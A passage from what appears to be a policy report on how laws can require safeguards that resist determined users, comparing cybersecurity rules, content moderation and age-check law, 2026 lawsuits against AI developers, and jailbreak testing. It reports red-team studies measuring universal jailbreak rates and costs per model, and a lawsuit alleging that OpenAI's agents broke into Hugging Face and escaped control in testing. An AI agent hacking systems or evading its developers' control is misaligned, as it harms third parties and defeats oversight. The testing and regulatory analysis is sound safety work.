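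Honest users, not attackers, undermined this rule, so it is relevant to AI measures that depend on users' cooperation. If a statute required chatbots to ask why a user wanted help with a chemistry question, people would soon learn which answer let them continue. The requirement might remain in the statute long after the developer had stopped learning anything from the answers. If other laws and contracts copied it without a way to follow later corrections, it would also spread, as the 90-day rule did.

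### A list of flaws with repair dates

In November 2021 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a directive requiring federal civilian agencies to repair every flaw in its new catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers are already using, by the date shown. CISA can update this requirement by adding flaws to the catalogue, without rewriting the directive. It adds a flaw when the flaw has an official identification number, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update from the maker. The flaw's severity score does not determine whether it is added.

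The directive allowed two weeks to fix recent flaws and six months for older ones, and let CISA set shorter deadlines in an emergency. In practice, CISA has often allowed three weeks. Each new entry in the catalogue creates a legal duty, although the text of the directive stays the same. The catalogue began with about 300 flaws and passed 1,000 in 2023. It is selective because it lists only flaws that attackers have exploited, which CISA estimated at launch to be fewer than 4% of all known flaws.

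Organisations repair listed flaws sooner. The security ratings company Bitsight reported in 2024 that the median repair took 174 days for flaws in the catalogue and 621 days for others. That comparison overstates the catalogue's effect, because flaws under attack get more publicity and would be repaired faster anyway. According to CISA's 2023 figures, the agencies bound by the directive fixed listed flaws an average of nine days sooner than unlisted ones, and 36 days sooner on systems exposed to the internet. The same problem affects these figures, but they suggest that deadlines help where someone tracks them.

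Verizon's 2024 study of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical listed flaws after an update became available, while mass attacks typically appeared within five days. Much of the delay occurs because thousands of organisations must each install the update. Organisations that use hosted AI models don't have to install updates to them, so the deadline for fixing those models could reasonably be shorter.

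Two features of the catalogue do not transfer easily to AI. CISA lists a flaw only when a remedy exists, but a developer may know about a jailbreak for weeks before it can train a classifier that blocks the jailbreak without also blocking legitimate work. An AI rule would need an interim duty, such as closer monitoring or restricting the affected function. CISA also publishes its list, because the operators who must install the updates need to see it, but a public list of working jailbreaks would mainly help people who wanted to use them. Since only a few companies host the most capable models, a regulator could send them entries in confidence, which would also alert one developer to a method that had worked on another's model.

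### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act extends repair duties to the makers of most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must generally provide security updates for at least five years. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

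The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, even if it does not yet understand the cause, and fuller details within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy.

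An ordinary jailbreak probably does not trigger these duties. The Act refers to a malicious actor who exploits a flaw in a system without its owner's permission, which raises the same difficulty as "unauthorised" in Article 15 of the AI Act. A chatbot that people can reach only through a website may also count as a service outside the Act. A drafter who wanted to adopt the 24-hour warning would have to define the trigger as a confirmed bypass of a stated severity, regardless of who carried it out.

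### The duty applied to AI developers in 2026

American authorities have begun to apply these broad duties to AI. In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about possible consumer protection violations, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. With both marketing material and safeguard records, the agency could compare what the companies advertised with what they knew. The demands gather evidence for possible litigation and do not accuse anyone of a breach.

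OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic had warned prospective investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models, and that the company would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

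Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Florida then asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

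Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, and Texas followed on 23 October, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not, especially for children. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the complaints also describe some guardrails as easy to circumvent. That allegation is the most relevant here, but most of the harms in the suits involve people who were not trying to defeat safeguards, such as users who received dangerous medical advice.

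California's suit, filed on 16 November, concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It claims unfair business practices, which state law bans, and public nuisance, which is interference with rights that the public shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each incident once, the two would owe $400,000 between them for 80 incidents. Counting every user whom OpenAI allegedly misled would produce a far larger sum. The state also wants court orders and the surrender of profits, which probably matter more than the penalties.

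Although state officials had said that the episode fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, the attorney general could still sue over it under these much older and broader laws. But because the laws are so broad, OpenAI could not have looked up in advance how closely they required it to watch its own test agents.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. OpenAI also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards since July. The first part of that reply is not a complete defence, because the tug owners in the Hooper case were held liable even though their competitors had no radios either. But California would still have to show that an effective precaution was available at a reasonable cost. *California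 sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's view that poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

OpenAI responded to the eight states that "no system can be perfect" and described its protections for teenagers as industry-leading, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Hand's test does not require perfection, so the states need to identify a worthwhile precaution OpenAI left out or a false claim it made. False claims will often be easier to prove, because a lawyer can compare an advertisement with an internal test result. But if courts mostly punish broken promises, companies have a reason to promise less, as they do under SB 53.

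Three other suits, over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, raise the question of who is responsible for a user's crime. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. American negligence law often treats a third party's crime as breaking the link between a careless act and the harm. It makes an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the act careless, as when a hotel leaves a guest's door unlocked and a burglar walks in. Safeguards against misuse exist to prevent other people's crimes, so in principle the exception fits them well. A plaintiff must still show that better safeguards would have prevented the harm, which is difficult if the same facts were available in any library.

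These cases are at an early stage, and any of them could settle without defining the standard of care, as Wyndham did. If the states win orders requiring "adequate" safeguards, OpenAI will probably cite LabMD, although that ruling does not bind state courts.

### Reasonable security under the five questions

Security law binds the company that holds the data or makes the product. In the Wyndham case, the victims were the company's own guests. But the victim of AI-written ransomware may never have used the model, so a company could dispute whether a consumer protection law covers that person. An AI statute should state that the duty protects third parties.

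Mandatory breach reports reveal some weaknesses, but liability can discourage firms from recording what they find. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods (2023) interviewed lawyers and investigators about data breach responses and found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a full report in case a plaintiff obtained it. An AI rule could require firms to write an account of every serious bypass and limit its use in private lawsuits, while still letting the regulator use it freely. Researchers who report bypasses in good faith also need legal protection.

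How fast the response comes depends heavily on the form of the rule. Wyndham was first breached in 2008, and the appeal ruling came in 2015. LabMD's file had leaked by 2008, and the litigation over it lasted until 2018. CISA can add a flaw to its catalogue within days of an attack and require a repair within two or three weeks.

The password rule wasted legitimate users' effort for years, and nobody had to weigh that burden before imposing it. Hand's formula accounts for this kind of burden, because B can include delays and false refusals as well as the developer's spending. CISA's catalogue involves no such weighing. A strict repair deadline for AI, with no limit on false refusals, could lead a developer to block a whole subject until it had a better fix.

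Proving that a developer missed a repair deadline is as easy as proving that it had no classifier. But when the parties dispute whether an existing safeguard was strong enough, the result may depend on which side bears the burden of proof. The European approach, which makes the company justify its measures, would suit AI better, provided that the developer has kept its records.

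## Platforms whose users evade moderation: online content law

Social media companies faced users who evade safeguards long before AI developers did. Their users upload banned videos and pirated films, lie about their age, and try another method when a platform blocks them. Legislators have written the platforms' duties in several ways. Age limits are the closest match to an AI safeguard, and Australia now has a year of figures on how many children still get past its limit.

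### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Rosen (2019) gives the company's account in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. The live broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, after about 4,000 views in total. By then a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy. In the first 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after they were posted.

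Of the copies Facebook found, it blocked about 80% before anyone could see them. The share of all copies it blocked was lower, because the 80% figure leaves out the copies it missed. Seven weeks later, CNN (2019) showed Facebook a copy that had been online since the first day and had 3,400 views.

Facebook searched for copies by hashing. Software breaks a video into key frames, computes a short code for each one, and compares the codes with a database of codes from banned videos. Platforms use perceptual hashes, which give similar pictures similar codes, because changing one pixel changes the whole code in an ordinary file hash. Facebook's PDQ, which it released to other companies later in 2019, turns a picture into 256 ones and zeros and normally treats two pictures as a match if at most 31 of them differ. A higher limit would catch more of the heavily edited copies but also match more unrelated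 pictures.

An edited copy escapes detection if its codes differ too much from those in the database. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Rosen describes a core group who kept editing and re-uploading it to defeat detection, but many other people altered it unintentionally, for example by filming a computer screen with a phone. Facebook added audio matching, which could recognise the soundtrack when the picture had changed too much. It also shared the versions it had found with other companies (Sonderby, 2019, *Update on New Zealand*).

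A filter that checks requests against a list of known jailbreak prompts has a similar weakness, probably a worse one, because a user can reword a prompt completely and keep its effect, while an edited video still has to show the attack. Recognising the content itself instead is harder. Facebook's AI classifiers missed the original broadcast because they had few examples of such attacks to learn from. Rosen adds that if the system flagged thousands of innocent video-game streams, reviewers could miss a real attack among them.

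### Four ways to write the duty

| Type of duty | Law | What the platform must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal deadline | Germany's NetzDG, 2017 to 2024 | Remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint | €50 million |
| Removal deadline | EU terrorist content regulation, since June 2022 | Remove content within one hour of an official order | 4% of world turnover |
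| Best efforts | Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive | Keep off works that their owners have identified | Liability for the infringement |
| Risk mitigation | EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks every year and reduce them | 6% of world turnover |
| Duties with codes | UK Online Safety Act 2023 | Meet broad duties, usually by following the regulator's code | £18 million or 10% of world revenue, whichever is higher |

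A deadline works well against a platform that ignores complaints, but it gives the platform a reason to make complaining difficult. In the first half of 2018, YouTube received about 215,000 complaints under NetzDG and Facebook received only 1,704, partly because Facebook's form was hard to find. German authorities fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for under-reporting complaints.

Under the terrorist content regulation, a platform has one hour to remove content after a national authority issues an order. Facebook would have met that deadline for the original Christchurch video, but the deadline would have done little about the copies, because an official has to find each one before ordering its removal. The regulation therefore also requires a platform to take further measures of its own choice if an authority decides that it is exposed to terrorist content, for instance because it has had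 two final removal orders in 12 months. An AI rule could similarly give a developer additional duties after a second confirmed bypass of the same safeguard.

Article 17 makes a video platform liable for unlicensed works that users upload, unless it meets certain conditions. It must have made "best efforts" to get a licence and, by "high industry standards of professional diligence", to block the specific works that owners have told it about. When an owner reports a copy, the platform must remove it and try to prevent its return. The platform's size and the cost of suitable tools affect how much it has to do. The list of works can grow without any change to the law, as the American catalogue of exploited software flaws does.

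The article also forbids platforms to block lawful uploads, such as quotation and parody. Poland challenged the article in the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld it in 2022, partly because of this protection. The Court held that a filter would violate freedom of expression if it could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads. A drafter could likewise require developers to make best efforts against listed bypasses, but forbid them to do this by blocking a whole subject.

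The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children, including how "intentional manipulation" of the service affects those risks. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation, and outside auditors check compliance every year. These services must therefore plan for evasive users from the start, just as the EU AI Act's code requires of providers of the most capable models.

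Inadequate mitigation is hard to prove. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned narrower duties. The Commission found that X's paid blue ticks misled users, its advertising archive was inadequate, and X obstructed researchers' access to data.

In Britain, Parliament wrote broad duties and left the details to the communications regulator, Ofcom. A platform that follows Ofcom's code counts as complying. It may use other measures if they meet the duty and it keeps a record of them. The code can be quite specific, and calls for many services to use hash matching against known images of child sexual abuse. Ofcom can revise a code without a new Act, although Parliament can reject the revision. As with Ohio's cybersecurity safe harbour, the danger is that a platform following an outdated code keeps its legal protection until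 the code is revised.

### Britain's "highly effective" age checks

An age check has many of the same problems as an AI safeguard. The company runs it on its own service, and the users it should stop want to get in and can learn how from friends.

Under the Online Safety Act, services that publish pornography must use age checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child, so that children are "not normally able" to see it. This duty took effect in January 2025, and a similar duty for platforms that let users post pornography followed on 25 July. Because of the word "normally", one teenager getting through does not prove a breach.

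Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025) sets four criteria for age assurance methods. A method must be technically accurate (it works in tests), robust (it also works in real conditions), reliable (its results are consistent and rest on trustworthy evidence) and fair to different groups of users. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* lists methods that can qualify, such as photo identification, facial age estimation and credit card checks. Asking users to state their age cannot qualify, nor can debit card payments, since children can have debit cards.

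Ofcom declined "at this stage" to set a threshold such as 99% accuracy for "highly effective" age assurance, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom begin process of imposing age verification on UK internet sites* (2025). PC Gamer complained in *UK regulators explain what highly effective age assurance for the Online Safety* that a later joint statement by Ofcom and the privacy regulator still did not explain how to assess the criteria. In practice, "highly effective" combines a list of acceptable methods with a general duty to use them well, although it sounds like a performance standard.

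The guidance is more precise about circumvention. A service should counter methods that are easily accessible to children and that it is reasonable to assume they may use, and it should not host material that encourages children to get past the checks. As with the American engine rule, a method that only an expert can use may fall outside the duty until someone builds an app that makes it easy for children.

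A virtual private network (VPN) routes a user's traffic through another location, often abroad, so a website may not detect that the user is in Britain. When the July duties took effect, the Swiss company Proton reported that hourly sign-ups for its VPN had risen by more than 1,400%. Ofcom later reported that daily VPN users across the country rose from about 650,000 before the change to more than 1.4 million in mid-August. The number then fell to about 900,000 in November, still nearly 40% above its earlier level. These figures do not show how many of the new users were children, since adults also have good reason to use a VPN if they don't want to give a pornography site their passport.

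In July 2026 Ofcom reviewed the first six months of these duties in its *Report on the use of age assurance*. It counted more than 69 million age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Ofcom concluded that circumvention "appears low", but warned that some people may not have admitted to it.

Users moving to sites without age checks looks like a bigger problem than users bypassing the checks. The ten largest pornography sites in Britain and most of the top 100 now check ages. However, almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no checks, and children could find them through search engines. Some of these sites gained visitors, while many that had introduced checks lost them. Similarly, strengthening a chatbot's filter will not stop someone who wants ransomware from switching to an open-weight model.

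Ofcom also found that some services had omitted important steps. One was liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera. Another was a "challenge age". Because a facial estimate can be off by several years, a site with a limit of 18 might accept only people whom the software judges to be at least 25, and ask everyone else for stronger proof. The safety margin that Anthropic built into Fable 5's classifiers is based on the same idea. Both burden honest users. A 20-year-old, for example, has to show the site identification despite being over 18.

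### Australia's "reasonable steps"

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, has focused on ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. According to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), compliance depends on a platform's "systems and processes, not individual accounts". The maximum penalty was A$49.5 million.

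Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocked more than 310,000 others by early March. These totals are not counts of children, since one child may have several accounts, and some accounts were inactive. Meta (2026) reported that it had removed more than 750,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram by 30 June. By December its total was 1.536 million, according to Telecompaper's *Meta removes 1.5 million under-16 accounts in Australia*. The total doubled in about five months, which suggests that hundreds of thousands of under-16 accounts had stayed open through the first half-year or that children kept opening new ones.

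Surveys give a better idea of how many children remain. eSafety questioned 898 parents early in 2026 and began a separate two-year study of more than 4,000 children and families. Two other sets of figures came out in June, one from research by the data company Pureprofile (AdNews, *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban*, 2026) and one from a study of 12- to 15-year-olds (Stanciuc, *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, 2026).

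| Survey | What it measured | Before the law | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety's parents, January to February 2026 | Child aged 8 to 15 has an account | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| eSafety's two-year study, March 2026 | Child under 16 has an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| eSafety's two-year study, March 2026 | Child under 16 uses a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Pureprofile, June 2026 | Child under 16 still uses social media | Not given | 78% |
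| Study of ages 12 to 15, June 2026 | Child still uses social media | Not given | 85% |

The law bans children from having accounts but not from using platforms without one, so a child who watches YouTube without logging in does not count as a failure. Figures on accounts are therefore a fairer test than figures on use, and they show a modest fall. Parents reported that about seven in ten children who already had accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok kept them. eSafety found substantial differences between platforms, which suggests that the companies' efforts affect the result.

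Most of these children had few or no age checks to defeat. Two-thirds of the parents whose child still had an account said the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age. In Pureprofile's survey, only 31% of children had ever had a face scan, though nearly half of those said they had passed as 16 or older.

eSafety found design faults in the age checks that platforms did run. At least one platform invited children who had already said they were under 16 to try to prove they were older. Facial age estimation makes more errors for people close to the age limit, so some 14- and 15-year-olds were bound to pass. Some platforms also allowed ten or more attempts, although the technology's suppliers generally recommend no more than five.

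Repeated attempts matter a great deal. Suppose a scan wrongly passes a particular 15-year-old 30% of the time, and that each result is independent of the last. The chance of passing at least once is then

1 − 0.7ⁿ

after n attempts, or 83% after five and 97% after ten. Scans of the same face are not really independent, so the true increase would be smaller. Still, a limit of five may not be enough, and eSafety's other recommendation, to require a different and stronger check when there is reason to doubt the first result, is probably more useful. An AI model that varies its answers presents the same problem if a user can send a refused request again and again.

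In June 2026 the government proposed to double the maximum penalty to A$99 million. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports that eSafety would also gain wider powers to demand evidence, including from app stores and age-check suppliers. Pinsent Masons reports that the higher penalty would apply to systematic breaches, and that critics called the changes premature because the law had not had enough time to work. A separate bill would create a broader digital duty of care, with risk assessments and rules on age checks. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee examined it in November in *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026).

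eSafety had still not begun penalty proceedings over the age limit by mid-August, MLex (2026) reported. In December it was still investigating several platforms, including Meta's, according to Smalley (2026), in *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16*. The law also faces two constitutional challenges, which the High Court heard in November. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, reports that a rights group argues that the ban violates young people's freedom of political communication, while Reddit objects on grounds that include privacy.

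### Chatbots and image generators

Britain's Online Safety Act already covers some AI tools. Ofcom's guidance treats a company that offers an image generator as the publisher of any pornography it produces, even if only the user who requested it can see it. The company must check users' ages or stop the tool from producing pornography. To stop it, the guidance suggests blocking certain words in prompts, adding classifiers, removing pornography from the training data and having testers try to defeat the safeguards. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a site for making fake nude images, £50,000 for failing to check ages. But the Act excludes text-only pornography, so this duty does not cover a chatbot that only writes erotic stories.

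The Grok cases tested these laws on a much larger scale. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

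Many of these users didn't need to bypass any safeguard, because Grok did what they asked. X restricted the function to paying subscribers on 9 January, and a few days later said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reporters found that the separate Grok app still produced such images. A legal duty to add safeguards should therefore cover every service through which a developer offers the same function.

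Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate how the stand-alone Grok service created illegal images, because the Online Safety Act did not cover every chatbot. The Act covered a chatbot only if users could share its output with other users on the service, if it searched several websites, or if it could produce pornography. Because of the pornography condition, Ofcom could still examine whether xAI had to check users' ages. The British government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

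The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January, using the Digital Services Act's existing duties on systemic risk. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Because these duties are broad, the Commission did not have to show that lawmakers had foreseen image generators. But the duties applied because Grok was part of a very large platform, and a stand-alone chatbot is harder to fit into the Act. ChatGPT may qualify as a search engine, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of its search function in 2025, well above the Act's threshold of 45 million.

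Indonesia and Malaysia responded faster by temporarily blocking Grok. That stopped the abuse for most people there within days, but also cut off everyone who used Grok for something else.

### What over-removal and lost privacy cost

Matching has clear benefits when nearly everyone agrees that the material is harmful. Without it, 1.2 million more copies of the Christchurch video would have appeared on Facebook in a day. But Facebook also banned some legitimate speech, including short extracts in news reports and copies that people shared to condemn the attack.

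Errors are more common in copyright, where the same clip may be infringement in one video and lawful criticism in another. In the first half of 2021, YouTube's matching system made more than 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million and won 60% of the disputes. That is roughly 2.2 million mistakes, or 0.3% of all claims, and some uploaders with a good case probably never filed a dispute.

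The evidence is mixed on whether NetzDG led platforms to delete too much. YouTube removed only about 27% of the posts in its early complaints, although critics had feared that the threat of large fines would make platforms delete whatever anyone reported. However, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, examined deleted comments from large German pages on Facebook and YouTube in 2024 and found that more than 98% were legal. That figure does not show that NetzDG caused the deletions, because platforms also enforce their own rules, which ban a lot of lawful speech.

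Age checks create a privacy risk for everyone who has to complete one. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers who had breached a supplier might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to appeal decisions about their age. If suppliers deleted documents immediately after each check, such a breach would do less damage, but investigators would have less evidence of how well the check had worked.

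It is too early to say whether Australia's gains outweigh these drawbacks. eSafety reports that fewer children now feel they are missing out by not having social media (36.3%, down from 43.3%). But the regulator saw no notable change in complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse in the first two months of 2026. Parents of some children, especially girls and those aged 10 to 12, have also become less aware of what their children do on social media. The lesson for drafters of AI rules is that the number of blocked accounts, like the number of blocked prompts, measures a safeguard's activity rather than the harm it prevents.

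### Content law and the five questions

These laws bind platforms but generally not users. This makes sense when millions of people, many of them children, try the same way around a safeguard. But the approach leaves gaps when responsibility lies elsewhere, for example with a search engine that leads children to unchecked sites or a chatbot that is not part of a platform.

Platforms learn of evasion mainly from complaints, and they control how easy it is to complain. Some Australian platforms asked a parent for a lawyer's letter before acting on a report about the parent's own child. Regulators can avoid this problem by surveying users directly. eSafety's surveys showed within weeks that most children with accounts had kept them. Surveys would be much less useful for AI, because people won't tell a researcher that they have used a chatbot to write ransomware, whereas they will say that their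 14-year-old is on Instagram.

A technical response can be much faster than a legal one. Facebook blocked most copies of the Christchurch attack video on the first day, while eSafety was still investigating a year after Australia's age limit began. A code or guidance can partly fill that gap if the regulator keeps it up to date.

Article 17 protects legitimate users most strongly because it forbids platforms from blocking lawful content as well as requiring them to remove unlawful content. A law that only sets a removal deadline penalises a platform for leaving up an illegal post but not for deleting a lawful one.

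Proving that a platform failed to take "reasonable steps" is as hard as proving a lack of reasonable care. eSafety has to establish which steps were available to the platform, how well they worked, what they cost and which ones it took. Platforms and their suppliers hold much of that information, which is why the Australian government wants stronger powers to obtain it.

### Can "reasonable steps" survive widespread circumvention?

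The duty still stands in law, and a platform does not breach it merely because children still have accounts, just as a company does not breach European data protection law merely because someone hacks it. But the duty may not be achieving much if platforms can comply with it while seven in ten children keep their accounts.

We do not yet know from Australia what happens when a platform does everything reasonable and children still get in. In most of the failures that parents reported, the child had no safeguard to defeat because the platform never asked for an age check. This should make the regulator's case easier. Platforms can limit repeated attempts, add a second kind of check and impose longer blocks after a child enters an under-16 birth date, and some already do. A court could find a platform unreasonable for omitting these measures, as Learned Hand faulted the tug owners for not equipping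 their tugs with radios.

The duty can keep up with new forms of circumvention if somebody turns each one into a specific expectation. eSafety did this informally in March when it published its list of poor practices, and an AI statute could make the process formal. The regulator would send developers a confidential notice describing a bypass that had become common and a countermeasure that worked. After a set date, any developer that had adopted neither the countermeasure nor an equivalent would have to prove that its safeguards were still reasonable. The regulator would then not have to argue the whole case again each time users found a new bypass.

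Even then, "reasonable steps" would suit some AI harms much better than others. A child who gets onto Instagram at 14 does not let every other child in, and an age limit that keeps out only some children may still be worth having. For requests where a single success could be catastrophic, such as help with a biological weapon, the law needs to require a minimum level of resistance to evasion before release, which "reasonable steps" does not do.

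## Writing the test: how to measure resistance to determined users

A standard that requires a minimum level of resistance before release needs a test, and no test can include every attack that users might invent. The drafter has to limit the attack by specifying who carries it out, which product they attack, what help they get, how long they have, and what counts as defeating the safeguard. Testers of medicine bottles and safes settled the same questions decades ago.

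### Bounded attacks on bottles and safes

The American rule on child-resistant packaging, 16 CFR 1700.20, uses children as the attackers. A tester gives closed packages to children aged 42 to 51 months and lets them try for five minutes. The tester then shows those who failed how to open one, tells them they can use their teeth, and gives them five more minutes. At least 85% of the children must fail before the demonstration, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten minutes. A clear result can end the test after 50 children, while a close one can extend it to 200. A hundred adults aged 50 to 70 also try the package, and at least 90% must open it and close it properly.

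The demonstration is the part most worth copying because it measures how much protection remains after people learn the method, as they do whenever somebody posts a jailbreak for an AI safeguard.

UL 687, a standard from the American testing company UL, rates safes by how long they resist attack. A TL-15 safe must resist 15 minutes of attack with common hand and power tools. A TL-30 safe must resist 30 minutes with a longer list of tools, and higher ratings add cutting torches and explosives. The testers know how the safe is built, and the clock runs only while they are working on it. They succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of a stated size. Buyers can use the rating to judge how much attack a safe can withstand, but it doesn't mean the safe is burglar-proof.

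A burglar has to spend those 15 minutes again on every safe, but once one user finds a way to bypass an AI safeguard, others can copy it. An AI test therefore needs separate results for how much effort it takes to find a new bypass and how well the product resists bypasses that are already public.

### The product under test

Testers can attack the bare model or the whole service, including its filters. They should test what users can get, which for an open-weight model means the model without its outer filters. For a hosted model, testing the model alone may understate the protection. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attacks on three Anthropic models through a standard programming interface, and notes that a production service's output filters and monitoring would lower the success rates further.

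The tested version also has to be the released version. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version. A rule could make a pass valid only for a named version of the model and its filters. Approving a new model based on an older model's result would be risky, because newer models don't always resist attacks better. In Franco's tests, the same two kinds of attack succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5 and 8.19% on its successor, Fable 5.1. Part of that difference may come from the attacking software, which was newer in the Fable 5.1 tests.

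Each type of harm needs its own pass mark. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on jailbreak testing, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. An average over all categories would have hidden the weak ones.

### FAR.AI's study and its Minimal Standard

The most useful template for a statutory test so far comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked the flagship models of four companies in July 2026. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million variants. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand.

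The researchers tried the variants on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they began with eight requests per domain. If a variant worked on at least half of those, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least half of the new ones, they tried it on all 72. They called a variant a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

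| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-built variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About 6% of the random variants were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's variants. A test that used only random variants would have badly underestimated what a practised attacker could do to the two weaker models.

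For Grok and Gemini, the last column divides what the researchers spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. An attacker usually needs only one, so they also estimated the cost to someone who screens each variant cheaply, fully tests the promising ones and stops at the first success. This estimate was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. The researchers found no universal jailbreak in biology for either model. If the attacker skips the screening, the estimate for Gemini's cyber safeguards rises from $581 to $6,200, which moves those safeguards from "moderate" to "strong" on the study's scale.

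A law that set a minimum cost to break would therefore have to specify the formula as well as the minimum. The formula also depends on what the developer charges for using the model, so a company that doubled its prices would double its measured cost to break without improving its safeguards. Measuring expert time avoids this problem, and a drafter who prefers dollars could at least set a standard price per attempt.

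Timm and colleagues turned their method into a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 says a developer should have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks can reliably yield usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. They argue that this level is justified because several developers already run the necessary defences, which are publicly described. A company that fails the standard has therefore left out something its competitors have. The tug owners would have been in the same position if most other tugs had carried radios.

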